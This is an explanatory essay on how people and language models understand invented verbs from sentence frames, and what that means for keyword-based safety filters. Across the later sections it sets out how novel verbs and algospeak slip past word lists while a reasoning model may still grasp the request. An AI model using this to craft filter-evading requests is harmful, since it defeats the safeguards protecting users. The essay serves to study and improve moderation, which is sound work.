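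Johnson and Goldberg say that their results "do not speak to" whether the meaning belongs to a phrase or to a lexical template. Lebani and Lenci later reproduced the effect with a computer model that builds each frame's meaning from the verbs that typically occur in it. Known verbs could therefore be enough to explain the effect. But constructionists also think that people learn frames from verbs, so we cannot tell from the model where people store the result.

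Nicolaisen tracked where people looked instead of asking them what a verb meant. Twenty native English speakers saw two cartoon figures, Mr. Pink and Mr. Green, and then a clothespin and a sock. They heard either "Mr. Pink is clothespinning Mr. Green the sock" or "Mr. Pink has clothespinned Mr. Green the sock", and had to decide which of three black squares hid the sock. If they understood the sentence as a transfer, they should have looked at the square beside Mr. Green after hearing *has*. In the two seconds after the sentence, 41% of their glances were at that square when they had heard *has*, compared with 22% when they had heard *is*.

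Nicolaisen tested the ordinary verbs *hand* and *pass* on another 20 people. The difference between *is* and *has* appeared earlier than with the converted nouns, as soon as listeners heard the recipient's name. Overall, 64% of glances after the sentence went to the recipient's square, compared with 34% for the converted nouns. Nicolaisen also accepts that listeners may have thought of a verb like *give* once the sentence was over, so the experiment fits both accounts. But it suggests that people get the idea of a transfer later, and hold it less firmly, when the verb doesn't convey it.

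A familiar verb in the wrong frame also slows readers briefly. In *How to Sneeze a Napkin off the Table*, Ungerer, Antal and de Almeida (2026) had 80 people, and then another 120 in a replication, read sentences such as "Frank sneezed his napkin off the table" word by word. Readers slowed down just after the verb but recovered quickly at the path phrase. An eye-tracking experiment with 55 people found that they had more trouble with "Frank arrived his napkin off the table". A sneeze can move a napkin but an arrival hardly can, so a frame does not make sense of every verb. Again, readers could have recovered by recognising the frame or by deriving a new verb.

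### Children and an invented frame

Adults know thousands of verbs that might help them guess what a new one means, but very young children know far fewer. *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) summarises a classic 1990 experiment by Naigles on two-year-olds. It used preferential looking, in which children hear a sentence while two scenes play and researchers measure which scene they watch. The children took an invented verb to mean causing something to happen when they heard it in a transitive frame, but not when they heard it without an object.

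Other methods give weaker results. *Input effects on the acquisition of a novel phrasal construction in 5-year-olds* (Wonnacott, Boyd and colleagues, 2012) reports that children under three struggle to act out a sentence that puts a newly learned intransitive verb into a transitive frame. In one study, young children showed understanding of the transitive frame only after hearing familiar verbs in it. Toddlers seem to know something about frames, but known verbs may still be helping them, and Naigles's result does not rule out either account.

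Wonnacott and colleagues invented the frame as well as the verbs. They taught 42 children aged four and five a pattern that English lacks, in which "Chadding rabbit gorilla" meant that a gorilla approached a rabbit by hopping on its head. Each new verb named a different way of approaching. The children understood the pattern with verbs they had not heard before, more readily if they had learned it with four verbs instead of one. They had no English verb to use as a model, but they could have used the verbs they had just learned, so even this experiment leaves both explanations open.

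### What a frame leaves open

*On the Semantic Content of Subcategorization Frames* (Fisher, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1991) argues that frames carry "certain abstract semantic elements", such as transfer. "John gives a book to Mary" and "John tells a story to Mary" have the same frame, and both describe something passing from John to Mary, physically in the first sentence and mentally in the second.

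A second frame would distinguish *tell* from *give*, because only *tell* can take a clause about what somebody thinks or says, as in "John tells Mary that Bill is a spy". A child who hears a verb in both frames can therefore guess that it describes a transfer of information. Someone who sees a made-up verb only once in a message doesn't have this second clue.

Fisher and colleagues compared ordinary verbs in five experiments. Some people judged which verbs were closest in meaning, and others judged which frames each verb could take. Overall, verbs with similar meanings shared more frames. But the researchers suggest that frames mainly mark aspects of meaning that an observer cannot see and that apply to many kinds of events. This would explain why "hand", "throw" and "mail" can all share a frame, since they differ in the physical manner of the action, which is usually visible.

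Lupyan and Yang use one of Johnson and Goldberg's sentences, "He lorped it on the molp", to show how much of a sentence's meaning is unclear when the verb is unknown. The sentence brings *put* to mind more than *decorated*, but *lorped* could also mean "laid", "hung", "stacked" or "discovered". "Discovered" does not describe caused motion, because "on the molp" would then only give the object's location. A reader therefore cannot always tell which frame a sentence has without knowing something about the verb.

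But if the sentence begins "There was nowhere else to leave the car, so", *lorped* almost certainly means "parked", and a molp may be a kerb or the strip between two lanes. The added clause shows that *it* is the car but doesn't mention parking. Readers work that out because they know what drivers do when they cannot find a space.

### Where the harm would have to come from

Neither frame is harmful in itself, so any harm has to come from the nouns, the context or the apparent purpose. Two of Fisher and colleagues' examples, "John put a book on the table" and "John put poison in the cup", have the same verb and frame, and only the nouns make the second alarming. It would still be alarming if an invented verb replaced *put*.

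Readers who don't know the verb can still infer each noun's role from the sentence frame. If a nurse "mooped the patient the tablets", the patient presumably has them now. If the nurse "mooped the tablets from the patient", the patient has probably lost them. Both sentences use the same verb and nouns, so readers need the frame and the preposition to tell the two events apart. Whether either event is harmful depends on whether the patient needed the tablets or should not have had them.

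The purpose of an action can matter as much as the things involved. In Kaschak and Glenberg's prison story, the captors are starving Tom to make him name other members of a human rights group. Lyn crutches him the apple to keep him alive. Most readers will see this as a kindness, though the captors would call it smuggling. The frame conveys that Tom gets the apple, but readers need the story to judge whether to approve or object.

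Sometimes the important noun is in an earlier sentence. For example, one message might mention the car and a later one might contain only "He lorped it on the molp". A safety system that checked only the latest message would miss that noun, however well it recognised the frame.

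## What language models understand when the verb is unknown

Whether a filter's miss matters depends on what the target model understands. Researchers have adapted many of the experiments on people for language models, and the results vary with how much text surrounds the unknown word and with the type of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next word of a text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which affects the results considerably.

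### Early tests

In an early attempt to detect frames automatically, Jena Hwang and Martha Palmer (2015) used linguistic features of each sentence to identify caused-motion sentences and four subtypes of them. Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2024) point out in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena* that some of these features came from human annotators, so the method was of limited use on large amounts of raw text.

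Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, studied how language models represent sentence frames. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which changes with the surrounding sentence. They filled four frames with random real words, which gave nonsense such as "She traded her the epicenter". They measured how far the verb's embedding in RoBERTa, a 2019 model, was from the embeddings of *gave*, *made*, *put* and *took*. In every frame, the embedding was on average closest to that of the verb that typifies the frame. Random verbs in the ditransitive frame, for example, were closest to *gave*.

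The model seems to have added the idea of transfer to *traded* and other random verbs, but Li and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. Embeddings also carry information about neighbouring words, and by one estimate 87% of uses of *give* are ditransitive. The embedding of *traded* may have moved towards that of *gave* only because both verbs had two noun phrases after them. The researchers suggest testing instead whether a model infers from the sentence that somebody received something.

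Weissweiler and her co-authors collected 765 caused-motion sentences from Reddit, such as "I laughed myself onto the floor", and asked each model whether the object was moving. Then they replaced the verb with *throw* and asked again. The best model, Mixtral 8x7b, correctly answered "yes" both times for 69.75% of the sentences, and GPT-4 did so for 57.07%. The researchers concluded that all the models struggled with the motion that the frame adds.

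The breakdown of the errors makes the models look better. For 31.7% of the sentences, GPT-4 failed to recognise the motion even with *throw*, which suggests that it had trouble with the question and not with the frame. For only 11.2% did it answer "no" with the original verb and "yes" with *throw*. Among the sentences where it was right about *throw*, it was also right about the original verb roughly 84% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study, and the verbs were familiar ones such as *eat* and *steal*, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model handles an unknown verb.

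### Who gave and who received

*CxMP* tests the kind of inference that Li and colleagues had suggested. Each item has a sentence in a particular pattern, followed by two versions of a statement about its meaning, one right and one wrong. For "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", for example, the right version is "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna", and the wrong version has "Nancy" instead.

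For most models, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each version of the whole item. They add up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words) and divide by the number of tokens, so that longer texts are not at a disadvantage. The model is correct if the right version has the higher average, and guessing would score 50%. Other items swap the two names or ask about the receiver, because a model could otherwise get many items right by always choosing the first name.

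The benchmark has about 43,000 such items for nine sentence patterns. The table shows the four patterns that the researchers also tested with invented words, with A and B standing for names. The human scores are the share of items on which at least two of three English speakers chose the right statement.

| Frame | Example with ordinary words | Human score | Model's drop with invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
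| Ditransitive | A bought B a gift | 100% | larger |
| Caused motion | A pulled B out of the water | 97.3% | smaller |
| Resultative | A pushed B awake | 99.1% | larger |
| Intransitive motion | A ran into B | 99.1% | smaller |

With ordinary words, GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine patterns correctly. Small models trained on about as much text as a child hears scored close to chance, and even open models with 70 billion parameters had trouble with some patterns. In one model family, scores on most patterns began to rise at around 1.4 billion parameters. Instruction tuning helped with the frames in the table but made models worse at patterns such as "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma".

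Understanding a frame also takes more training than recognising correct grammar. During training, two versions of the OLMo 2 model both reached about 80% on a standard grammar test after some 50 billion tokens and hardly improved after that, but their scores on *CxMP* kept rising until the end, after trillions of tokens. Their answers on *CxMP* were random at first. Later they did much better on some versions of an item than on others, as a model would if it always picked the nearest name, so they seem to have relied on crude shortcuts. These differences shrank again towards the end of training.

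Still, a model could get many of these items right from the verb alone, since the meanings of *buy* and *pull* indicate a lot about who does what. The researchers therefore replaced the content words with invented ones and kept endings such as *-ed*. They tested only Llama-3.1-70B this way. Its scores fell markedly in all four frames but stayed slightly above chance. They fell less in the two motion frames, which contain prepositions such as *out of* and *into*, than in the ditransitive frame, where the model could use only word order.

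Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a model can understand "She mooped him something", and Llama did poorly. But the result probably underestimates how well models would do with real messages. The nouns were unknown as well as the verb, and comparing the probabilities of two strange texts gives a model no chance to reason about them. On the other hand, the invented words may have shared some letters with the originals, which could have helped Llama a little.

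### Classes of verbs before single verbs

A model could handle a new verb more easily if it had learned classes of verbs and not just individual ones. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, examined which a model learns first, using 450 snapshots of GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, from different points in its training. One set of 35 verbs, such as *give* and *sell*, takes a recipient after *to*, and another set of 36, such as *go* and *walk*, takes a destination. After "to the", a trained model predicts words like *public* or *family* with the first set and *airport* or *scene* with the second.

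For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many real sentences. They compared these averages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The two classes began to separate about 300 steps into a training run of 400,000 steps, about 50 steps before verbs within the same class began to differ. In a second comparison, between verbs like *speak with* and verbs like *spray with*, differences between and within classes appeared at the same time.

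Jian and Manning also built a simple model that only counts which words occur near each verb. In that model, differences between individual verbs appeared before verb classes, so the early classes in GPT-2 do not seem to be a by-product of the training text. GPT-2's order is also the reverse of the order in which Müller and Wechsler think children learn.

The experiment included no invented verbs, but it suggests that models have broad categories to which they could assign a new verb if the sentence contains enough clues. One of the 2026 studies tested whether they can do this.

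### Invented nouns, adjectives and verbs

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* contains three experiments, only one of which uses invented verbs. They are easy to confuse because the paper summarizes them together as showing that models "coerce, but do not preempt".

The coercion experiment uses invented nouns. In one text, four sentences show that a "glempkit" is a container, such as by having Jim rinse and cork it. The fifth is "Then he sipped the glempkit", which makes sense if he drank what was inside. In the other text in the pair, "tropmir" is a substance that Jim blends with milk, and the last sentence is "Then he chipped the tropmir", so the reader has to take the substance's name to mean its container. English speakers often name a container when they mean its contents, but they rarely do the opposite. Two annotators therefore found the first kind of text more natural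 in 94% of cases across 60 pairs.

GPT-5.4 matched this preference 75% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 60% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-32B scored highest at 85%, but the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the texts instead of asking it to choose, so its score isn't directly comparable. With ordinary words, as in "Mary drained the bottle", GPT-5.4 reached 90%.

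The better models therefore share a human preference about words they have never seen, which shows that they learned from four sentences what sort of thing a glempkit is. The experiment didn't include questions about what Jim drank, so it doesn't quite show that the models understood this. It also provides little evidence about how models handle an unknown verb, because *sip* is an ordinary one.

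The second experiment concerns statistical preemption, the process that blocks "explain me this". People say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat". In an earlier experiment, they put invented adjectives of the same type, such as *asneld*, before a noun 62% of the time, compared with 88% for other invented adjectives. GPT-5.4 was also less likely to put real adjectives of this type before a noun, but it put the invented ones there more often than other invented adjectives (75% against 65%). No model had a gap as large as the human one, although GPT-5.4 could sort the invented adjectives into the two types almost perfectly when asked.

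The third experiment uses invented verbs. Four context sentences show that *blesp* means something like *sell*, or that *brulm* means something like *transport*. The model then chooses between "Sarah blesped the document to her sister" and the ditransitive "Sarah blesped her sister the document". English allows both frames for verbs of transfer but rarely allows the ditransitive for verbs such as *pull* and *carry*, where the mover travels with the thing moved. A speaker who extended this pattern to new verbs would accept the ditransitive about half the time for *blesp* and hardly ever for *brulm*. The table shows how often each model preferred the ditransitive.

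| Model | Ordinary verbs of transfer | Ordinary verbs of motion | Invented verbs of transfer | Invented verbs of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 15% | 32.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 10% | 35% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.5% | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 25% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
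| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 27.5% | 35% | 32.5% |

Only the two OpenAI models kept a clear difference between the classes when the verbs were invented. The test had just 40 items, so GPT-5.4's gap of 12.5 points represents only a handful of answers. Each pair of options appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the same letter would get exactly 50%, which matches DeepSeek's scores.

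A model that chooses "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" may still fully understand the other version, so its preference doesn't measure comprehension. The paper's appendix has a more useful result for safety. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash whether each invented verb described transfer or motion, all three answered correctly for all 40 verbs, 20 of each kind. However, they worked this out from the context sentences, not from the frame of the sentence being tested.

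*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* discusses two related studies that help to explain the failure to preempt. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim showed models a new verb in one of the two frames and found that the models could then predict whether it also suited the other. Models can apparently learn such restrictions from examples of the verb in use, but not from its class alone. In 2026, Yixuan Wang and colleagues removed sentences like "made the rabbit vanish", which speakers use instead of "vanished the rabbit", from a model's training text. If models learned by preemption, this should have made wording like "vanished the rabbit" more likely. It became less likely, so the model had been treating the ordinary wording as evidence in favour of the odd one.

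A target model that lacks the human reluctance about new verbs in certain frames is, if anything, less likely to have trouble understanding sentences that use them.

### Whole passages of nonsense

The most impressive results come from longer texts. Lupyan and Yang replaced nearly all the content words in a passage with random invented strings, but kept the grammatical endings, punctuation and function words such as *the* and *into*. They asked a model to translate the result into ordinary English. In one passage, a man "sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp". The model wrote that he moves into an apartment building with his wife; in the original, he moves into an apartment downtown with his spouse. The passage came from an unpublished student essay, so the model could not have memorised it.

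Their main test used 150 passages averaging 557 tokens, with 50 each from podcasts, film and television scripts, and fiction. GPT-5.1 translated them with medium reasoning. To score each translation, they measured how similar its embedding was to the original's, where 1 means identical. The average was .59. Any two pieces of fiction resemble each other somewhat, so they also compared each translation with a different original of the same genre, and the average fell to .43. The gap of .16 shows that the translations captured something about their own passages beyond the genre.

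We can't infer much from the average score of .59 about how often the model understood a passage, because it falls in the middle range, where the measure is unclear. Lupyan and Yang say the measure works well for very good and very bad translations, but in the middle, a translation with the right gist and the wrong details gets about the same score as one with some correct details and the wrong gist. They found the first kind more common.

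Their example sentence shows the problem. The original describes an old mare grazing in the sunniest spot on a hillside. With the fuller context, the translation scored .64, well above the overall average, yet it replaced the mare with "the young person" and grazing with playing. A reader would still learn that somebody was moving about restlessly in some place, which is roughly what the sentence frames convey.

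Some of the best scores came from famous books. The translation of a passage from *Great Expectations* was almost word for word, with a similarity of .99, and only texts the model had seen in training scored this high. But memory does not explain the results in general. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, those from the training data averaged .69 and the new ones .61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

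The researchers also asked for a translation of each invented word. Verbs were among the easiest to recover and nouns among the hardest. The ten best-translated words included the very common verbs *thank*, *think*, *know*, *tell* and *speak*. Common words were easier in general, as were words that occurred several times in the passage. A rare verb for a specific action would presumably be harder to recover than *tell*.

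The difficulty with nouns matters because the harm in a request often depends on what the nouns refer to. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives several examples of translations that recover the events but misidentify the things involved. In one, the original is a post by somebody who bought a kind of Dutch bacon and wants to know whether it is safe to eat raw. The translation by OpenAI's o3 model correctly described a worried shopper who had tasted something and could not find a clear answer online, but it identified the product as the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers restored just one real noun, "Netherlands", the model's answer changed to smoked beef, which is close to the original.

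A real message with a novel verb will usually contain plenty of real nouns, so it should be much easier to understand than these passages. But it will also usually be much shorter, and the passages offer many clues besides frames, such as numbers, repeated words and the typical course of a story. Scores fell when Lupyan and Yang removed prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and also when they simplified the punctuation. To their surprise, the average did not fall when they replaced every content word with "BLANK", so that the model could no longer tell which words were repeated. Function words and word order therefore carry much of the information, but the experiment cannot separate the meaning of individual frames from that of the larger patterns they form.

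### The difference that reasoning makes

Lupyan and Yang report that base models fail at the task, instruction-tuned models without reasoning do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. This difference between models may be the most important finding for safety systems, because a target model that reasons could understand a message that a guard without reasoning cannot.

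Lupyan and Yang have not yet published scores for this comparison, and some of the difference may come from size. The open base and instruction-tuned models they list are 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, probably much smaller than GPT-5.1, and Lupyan and Yang note that smaller models largely fail too. A base model may also fail because it has never learned to follow instructions, even if it has learned a good deal about frames. In the coercion experiment with the glempkit, models only had to assign one text a higher probability than another. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 65% and the instruction-tuned version 53%, though this experiment again used a different measure.

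Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by running the same Qwen model with its reasoning switched on and off. They described invented languages to several models, without examples, and asked for translations. In one task, the ending *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. Both versions of Qwen did fairly well on this task, as did GPT-4o.

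The hardest task had about 17 rules, and its correct answer was mostly numbers and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues ran each model 50 times and compared its answers with the correct one on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen with reasoning had a median score of .6455 and sometimes got the answer exactly right. The next best model, GPT-4o, scored .0615, and Qwen without reasoning scored lower.

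These models were following explicit rules and did not have to guess what an unknown verb meant, so the size of the gap may not carry over. But in the two tasks, reasoning made little difference while the text still looked something like English, and an enormous difference once the familiar forms were gone. A message with a single invented verb is much closer to the first case. If the same pattern holds, a model without reasoning may cope with an occasional novel verb and fail only when many words are unfamiliar.

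It is unclear how reasoning helps. Lupyan and Yang do not know whether models first work out the topic of a passage and then fill in the words, or start from small patterns and build up. Either way, a model that writes out its steps can check a guess about one word against the rest of the passage and revise it, which is hard to do in a single pass.

### How much one sentence is enough for

A reader can learn little from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" except that some male did something. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out that he could be eating a toasted bagel or buying a used book. But when they put the sentence into a passage of seven or eight others, also full of invented words, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair". The model got the specific verb and the object from the passage, since it could not have got them from the frame.

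Lupyan and Yang found the same tendency when they gave a model some of their passages one sentence at a time. The translations improved as the context grew, and later sentences could help the model translate earlier ones. Its translation of the sentence about the mare scored .37 without the later text and .64 with it.

Models can also invent a context when the text does not provide one. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 strange sentences made of real words, such as "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", and had two small models describe situations in which the sentences would make sense. With these descriptions, people's average rating of how much sense the sentences made rose from about 3.9 to about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. For the thunderstorm sentence, one model described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run.

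Yet when the same two models rated the sentences without any context, they judged them more nonsensical than people did. Olsen and Padó suggest that the models may not have considered possible contexts unless asked to, although the people may have had an advantage because they rated sentences with and without contexts in turn. A model that can make sense of a strange sentence may not do so when asked only to score it.

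In single sentences, strong models can tell who gave and who received when the verb is familiar. When all the content words in a sentence were invented, the one model that *CxMP* tested did only slightly better than chance. After four sentences of context, models can reliably tell an invented verb of transfer from one of motion. They have recovered specific verbs and whole events only from longer passages, where success depends on reasoning and the details are often wrong.

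The case that matters most for filters is a current reasoning model reading a short message with ordinary nouns and one unknown verb. None of these studies tested this case, which falls between their experiments. Such a model would very probably understand who ends up with what, because it could use the familiar nouns as well as the frame. Whether it could also identify the specific action would depend on how far the nouns and the rest of the conversation narrowed down the possibilities.

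## What a word list catches and misses

A keyword filter can't match a verb that isn't on its list. It may still block a request that uses one if the request also contains a listed word. How often that happens depends on which words the list covers.

### How a filter matches words

Suppose a removals firm's chatbot must refuse requests to move pianos, and a customer writes "Are you MOVING pianos this week?" A full keyword filter would handle the message in four steps:

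1. Normalise the text. The filter changes everything to lower case and strips the punctuation, which leaves "are you moving pianos this week".
2. Reduce words to stems. It removes endings, so *moving*, *moved* and *moves* all become *move*, and *pianos* becomes *piano*.
3. Compare the stems with the list.
4. Act on any match, by blocking the message or by letting it through with a flag.

Some commercial filters skip some of these steps. *Denied words*, a chatbot company's support page, describes a filter that ignores case and punctuation but doesn't match parts of words, so the entry *crypto* catches "CRYPTO" but not "cryptography". Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* explains that operators of Gemini Enterprise can choose whether a ban on "Hello" also blocks "Helloworld". AWS uses exact matching, so a customer would presumably have to list *move*, *moves*, *moved* and *moving* separately.

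Now suppose the customer writes "Could you moop my piano up to the second floor?" Stemming would turn *mooped* or *mooping* into *moop*, but this doesn't help, because *moop* isn't on the list either. If L is the set of stems on the list and W is the set of stems in the message, the filter flags the message when their overlap, W ∩ L, contains at least one word. An unlisted verb is never in the overlap, so it has no more effect than *my* or *up*. With single-word entries, word order doesn't matter either. The filter treats "Pat mooped Chris the piano" the same as those five words shuffled, so the frame has no effect. The filter can stop the customer's request only by matching another word, which here is *piano*.

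Regular expressions, which Microsoft's lists accept, are a partial exception. An operator could write a pattern for any word followed by "my piano" or "the piano" and then by *up*, *down*, *into* or *onto*. This would crudely detect the caused-motion frame for one noun, and it would catch the mooping request. It would also flag a customer who "tuned the piano up to concert pitch", and it would miss "Could you moop it up the stairs?" The operator would need a similar pattern for every object that matters.

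### The removals firm in numbers

In this invented example, the firm receives 100 requests to move a piano. In 70, the verb is on the list, such as *move* or *carry*, and in the other 30 it is novel. Customers use the word *piano* in 56 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, or 80% of each group. Otherwise they write something like "it" or "the Steinway".

The firm also receives 200 harmless messages. Of these, 120 contain a listed verb, since most people who write to a removals firm want something moved. Twenty mention a piano, as in "Can you recommend a piano tuner?" Five do both, as in "Can you carry the sofa past the piano?"

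| The filter flags a message that contains | Piano requests missed (of 100) | Missed requests with a novel verb (of 30) | Harmless messages flagged (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a listed verb | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| a listed verb or *piano* | 6 | 6 | 135 |
| *piano* | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| a listed verb and *piano* | 44 | 30 | 5 |

The list of verbs misses every request with a novel verb. Adding the noun reduces the misses from 30 to 6 and raises recall from 70% to 94%. But the filter then flags all 20 harmless messages that mention a piano, up from five with the verbs alone.

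The listed verbs cause far more false alarms than the noun does, because moving things is the firm's business. It would therefore be reasonable to list only *piano*. The filter would then catch 80% of the requests, whether or not their verbs were novel. Requiring both a listed verb and the noun would cause the fewest false alarms, almost none, but it would miss all 30 requests with novel verbs, making it one of the two worst rules for catching them.

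*Piano* works well as an entry because customers have few other reasons to mention one. Some harmful requests also name something distinctive, such as a particular weapon, and a list can catch those whatever the verb is. Others use only ordinary nouns. To catch "the nurse mooped the patient the tablets", a list would have to include *patient* or *tablets*, and it would then flag a huge number of innocent medical questions. The proportion of real harmful requests that name something distinctive could be well above or below the 80% assumed here.

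Veale (2024) concludes in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* that short word lists are ineffective and long ones block too much. Veale describes WordFilter, a list that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots. It looks for its entries inside longer words, so it blocks *homology* and *Scunthorpe*. Coca-Cola used a much larger list in 2016 for a campaign in which people captioned animated images. Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through that list and found that it rejected *igloo*, *taco* and *capitalism*. Few of the rejected words were offensive in themselves, but someone could have used them to build an insult.

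### Who uses word lists now

The big cloud providers offer word lists mainly as an addition to trained classifiers. Microsoft tells customers that its default classifiers are enough for most moderation and that lists are for terms specific to their business. AWS suggests using its word filter for the names of competitors and products, as well as for offensive words. Both companies supply a ready-made list of profanities. If a list misses a novel verb, a classifier that checks the same message can still block the request.

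Word lists have a more official role in China. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. Its main text tells providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. Providers must also filter all training data, and keywords are one of the methods listed. For models that run on a user's device, the standard calls for "technologies such as keyword libraries" to review their output.

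An appendix marked "for reference" recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The main text doesn't specify a size. The appendix also recommends at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, including subversion, terrorism and obscenity, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so providers can largely choose the rest themselves. An earlier technical document, TC260-003 (2024), had a section on the keyword library in its main text, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

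The Chinese standard requires keyword methods in some places, but the 10,000 keywords are only guidance. It also doesn't treat keywords as sufficient. Its appendix calls for classification models to cover all 31 of the risks it lists, and for the keyword library to cover 17.

### *Unalive* and other new words

The best-known new verb to come out of content moderation is *unalive*, meaning "kill" or "die". According to Merriam-Webster's *unalive*, this use arose on platforms such as TikTok among people trying to keep their videos and comments from being flagged or removed. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) gives an older source, a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man* in which a character who cannot bring himself to say "kill" says "unalive" instead. The verb began to appear on TikTok in early 2021, and the American Dialect Society named it Euphemism of the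 Year for 2021. By 2024, teachers were telling the linguist Adam Aleksic about school essays on Hamlet "unaliving himself". The pupils had no filter to avoid and seem to have found the word more comfortable.

*Unalive* shows that people can understand a new verb that a list doesn't contain, but it is weak evidence of how much sentence frames help them. "Grandma almost unalived me", one of Merriam-Webster's examples, is a plain transitive sentence, so the frame gives readers little help. They can get the meaning from *un-* and *alive* instead.

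A moderator who knows about *unalive* can easily add it to a word list. Its forms are regular (*unalived*, *unaliving*, *unalives*), so a filter that reduces words to stems needs only one entry. That entry would also flag the essays on Hamlet that use it. A filter that matched *alive* anywhere in a word would have caught the verb from the start, but it would also have flagged people who wrote that they were glad to be alive.

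*Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) discusses *unalive* as an example of algospeak, the wording people adopt to avoid automated moderation. Platforms don't publish their lists, so users guess which words are banned and often avoid harmless ones too. New words built from familiar parts, like *unalive*, are less common in algospeak than words with altered sounds, and altered characters are among the most widespread methods. Novel verbs are therefore probably a fairly small part of what word lists miss.

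*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) found a different weakness in about two million chat messages from four children's games. The researchers collected the messages as players saw them, after moderation had masked some of the text in 4.3% of them. They divided the chat into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines and used a language model to search for harm. The model marked 7,254 blocks as unsafe, and the researchers then examined samples by hand.

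A study of Roblox's moderation system found that it masks isolated explicit terms but often misses harm that develops over a conversation. The study followed 94 users whose messages had been masked before and found that they changed their wording in later messages to get past the system. It observed the system only from outside, so it cannot show how much of the moderation depends on word lists, and it gives no separate figure for new verbs. Its main finding is closer to the case of the customer who mentions a piano in one message and asks the firm to "moop it up the stairs" in the next.

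Banning words can also encourage new ones. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* found that coded terms about mental health got past moderation on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram. It warns that censoring common terms can normalize the substitutes, which leaves the platform with new terms to catch. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same cycle in videos that promote eating disorders, where coded language also changes rapidly.

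### How quickly lists and models fall behind

Nobody seems to have measured how fast a word list goes out of date, though two sources offer plausible impressions. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) says that lists of hateful terms "can quickly become outdated", and an interviewer for Scientific American remarked that online words now rise and fall within days or weeks.

Most of the delay in blocking a new word comes from people, who have to notice it, work out what it means and decide whether blocking it is worth the false alarms. Microsoft says that a new entry usually takes effect within five minutes. Moderators had plenty of time to add the slang verb *unalive*, because it kept coming back for years. But if somebody invents a verb such as *moop* for a single message, moderators can't notice it beforehand, and adding it afterwards is pointless.

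Tests of hate-speech detectors have included changed wording for years. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* cites early work by Hosseini and colleagues, who deceived a detector with small changes to abusive words. In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 29 functional tests. Each uses short sentences to check one ability, such as recognising altered spellings or distinguishing hate speech from posts that quote it to condemn it, but none uses invented verbs.

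A language model could make up for an outdated list if it knew the new words or could work out their meanings. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) found that four leading models, since replaced by newer ones, often failed to recognise harassment in young people's slang. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions, including existing words with new meanings, and the best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.74% correctly. The benchmark doesn't separate expressions that may have been in a model's training data from later ones.

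*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) did separate them, using new Korean words and 21 models. The table shows average scores for words that appeared after each model's training data ended.

| Task | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word on its own | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it after seeing one sentence that uses it | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| Choose the right word for a gap in a sentence, from four options | 83.3% | 59.8% |

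Even for words from before the cutoff, the proprietary models could define only 34.7% without context. Models therefore fall behind too, and they are slower to update than lists, since an operator can add a word to a list in minutes but has to retrain a model to teach it the word permanently. Unlike a list, though, a model can learn something about a new word from a single sentence that uses it.

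The definition scores are strict because Kim and colleagues counted partly correct answers as wrong, while a moderator often needs only the gist. The words were new Korean vocabulary in general, not specifically verbs or algospeak, so the percentages may not apply to a verb like *unalive*.

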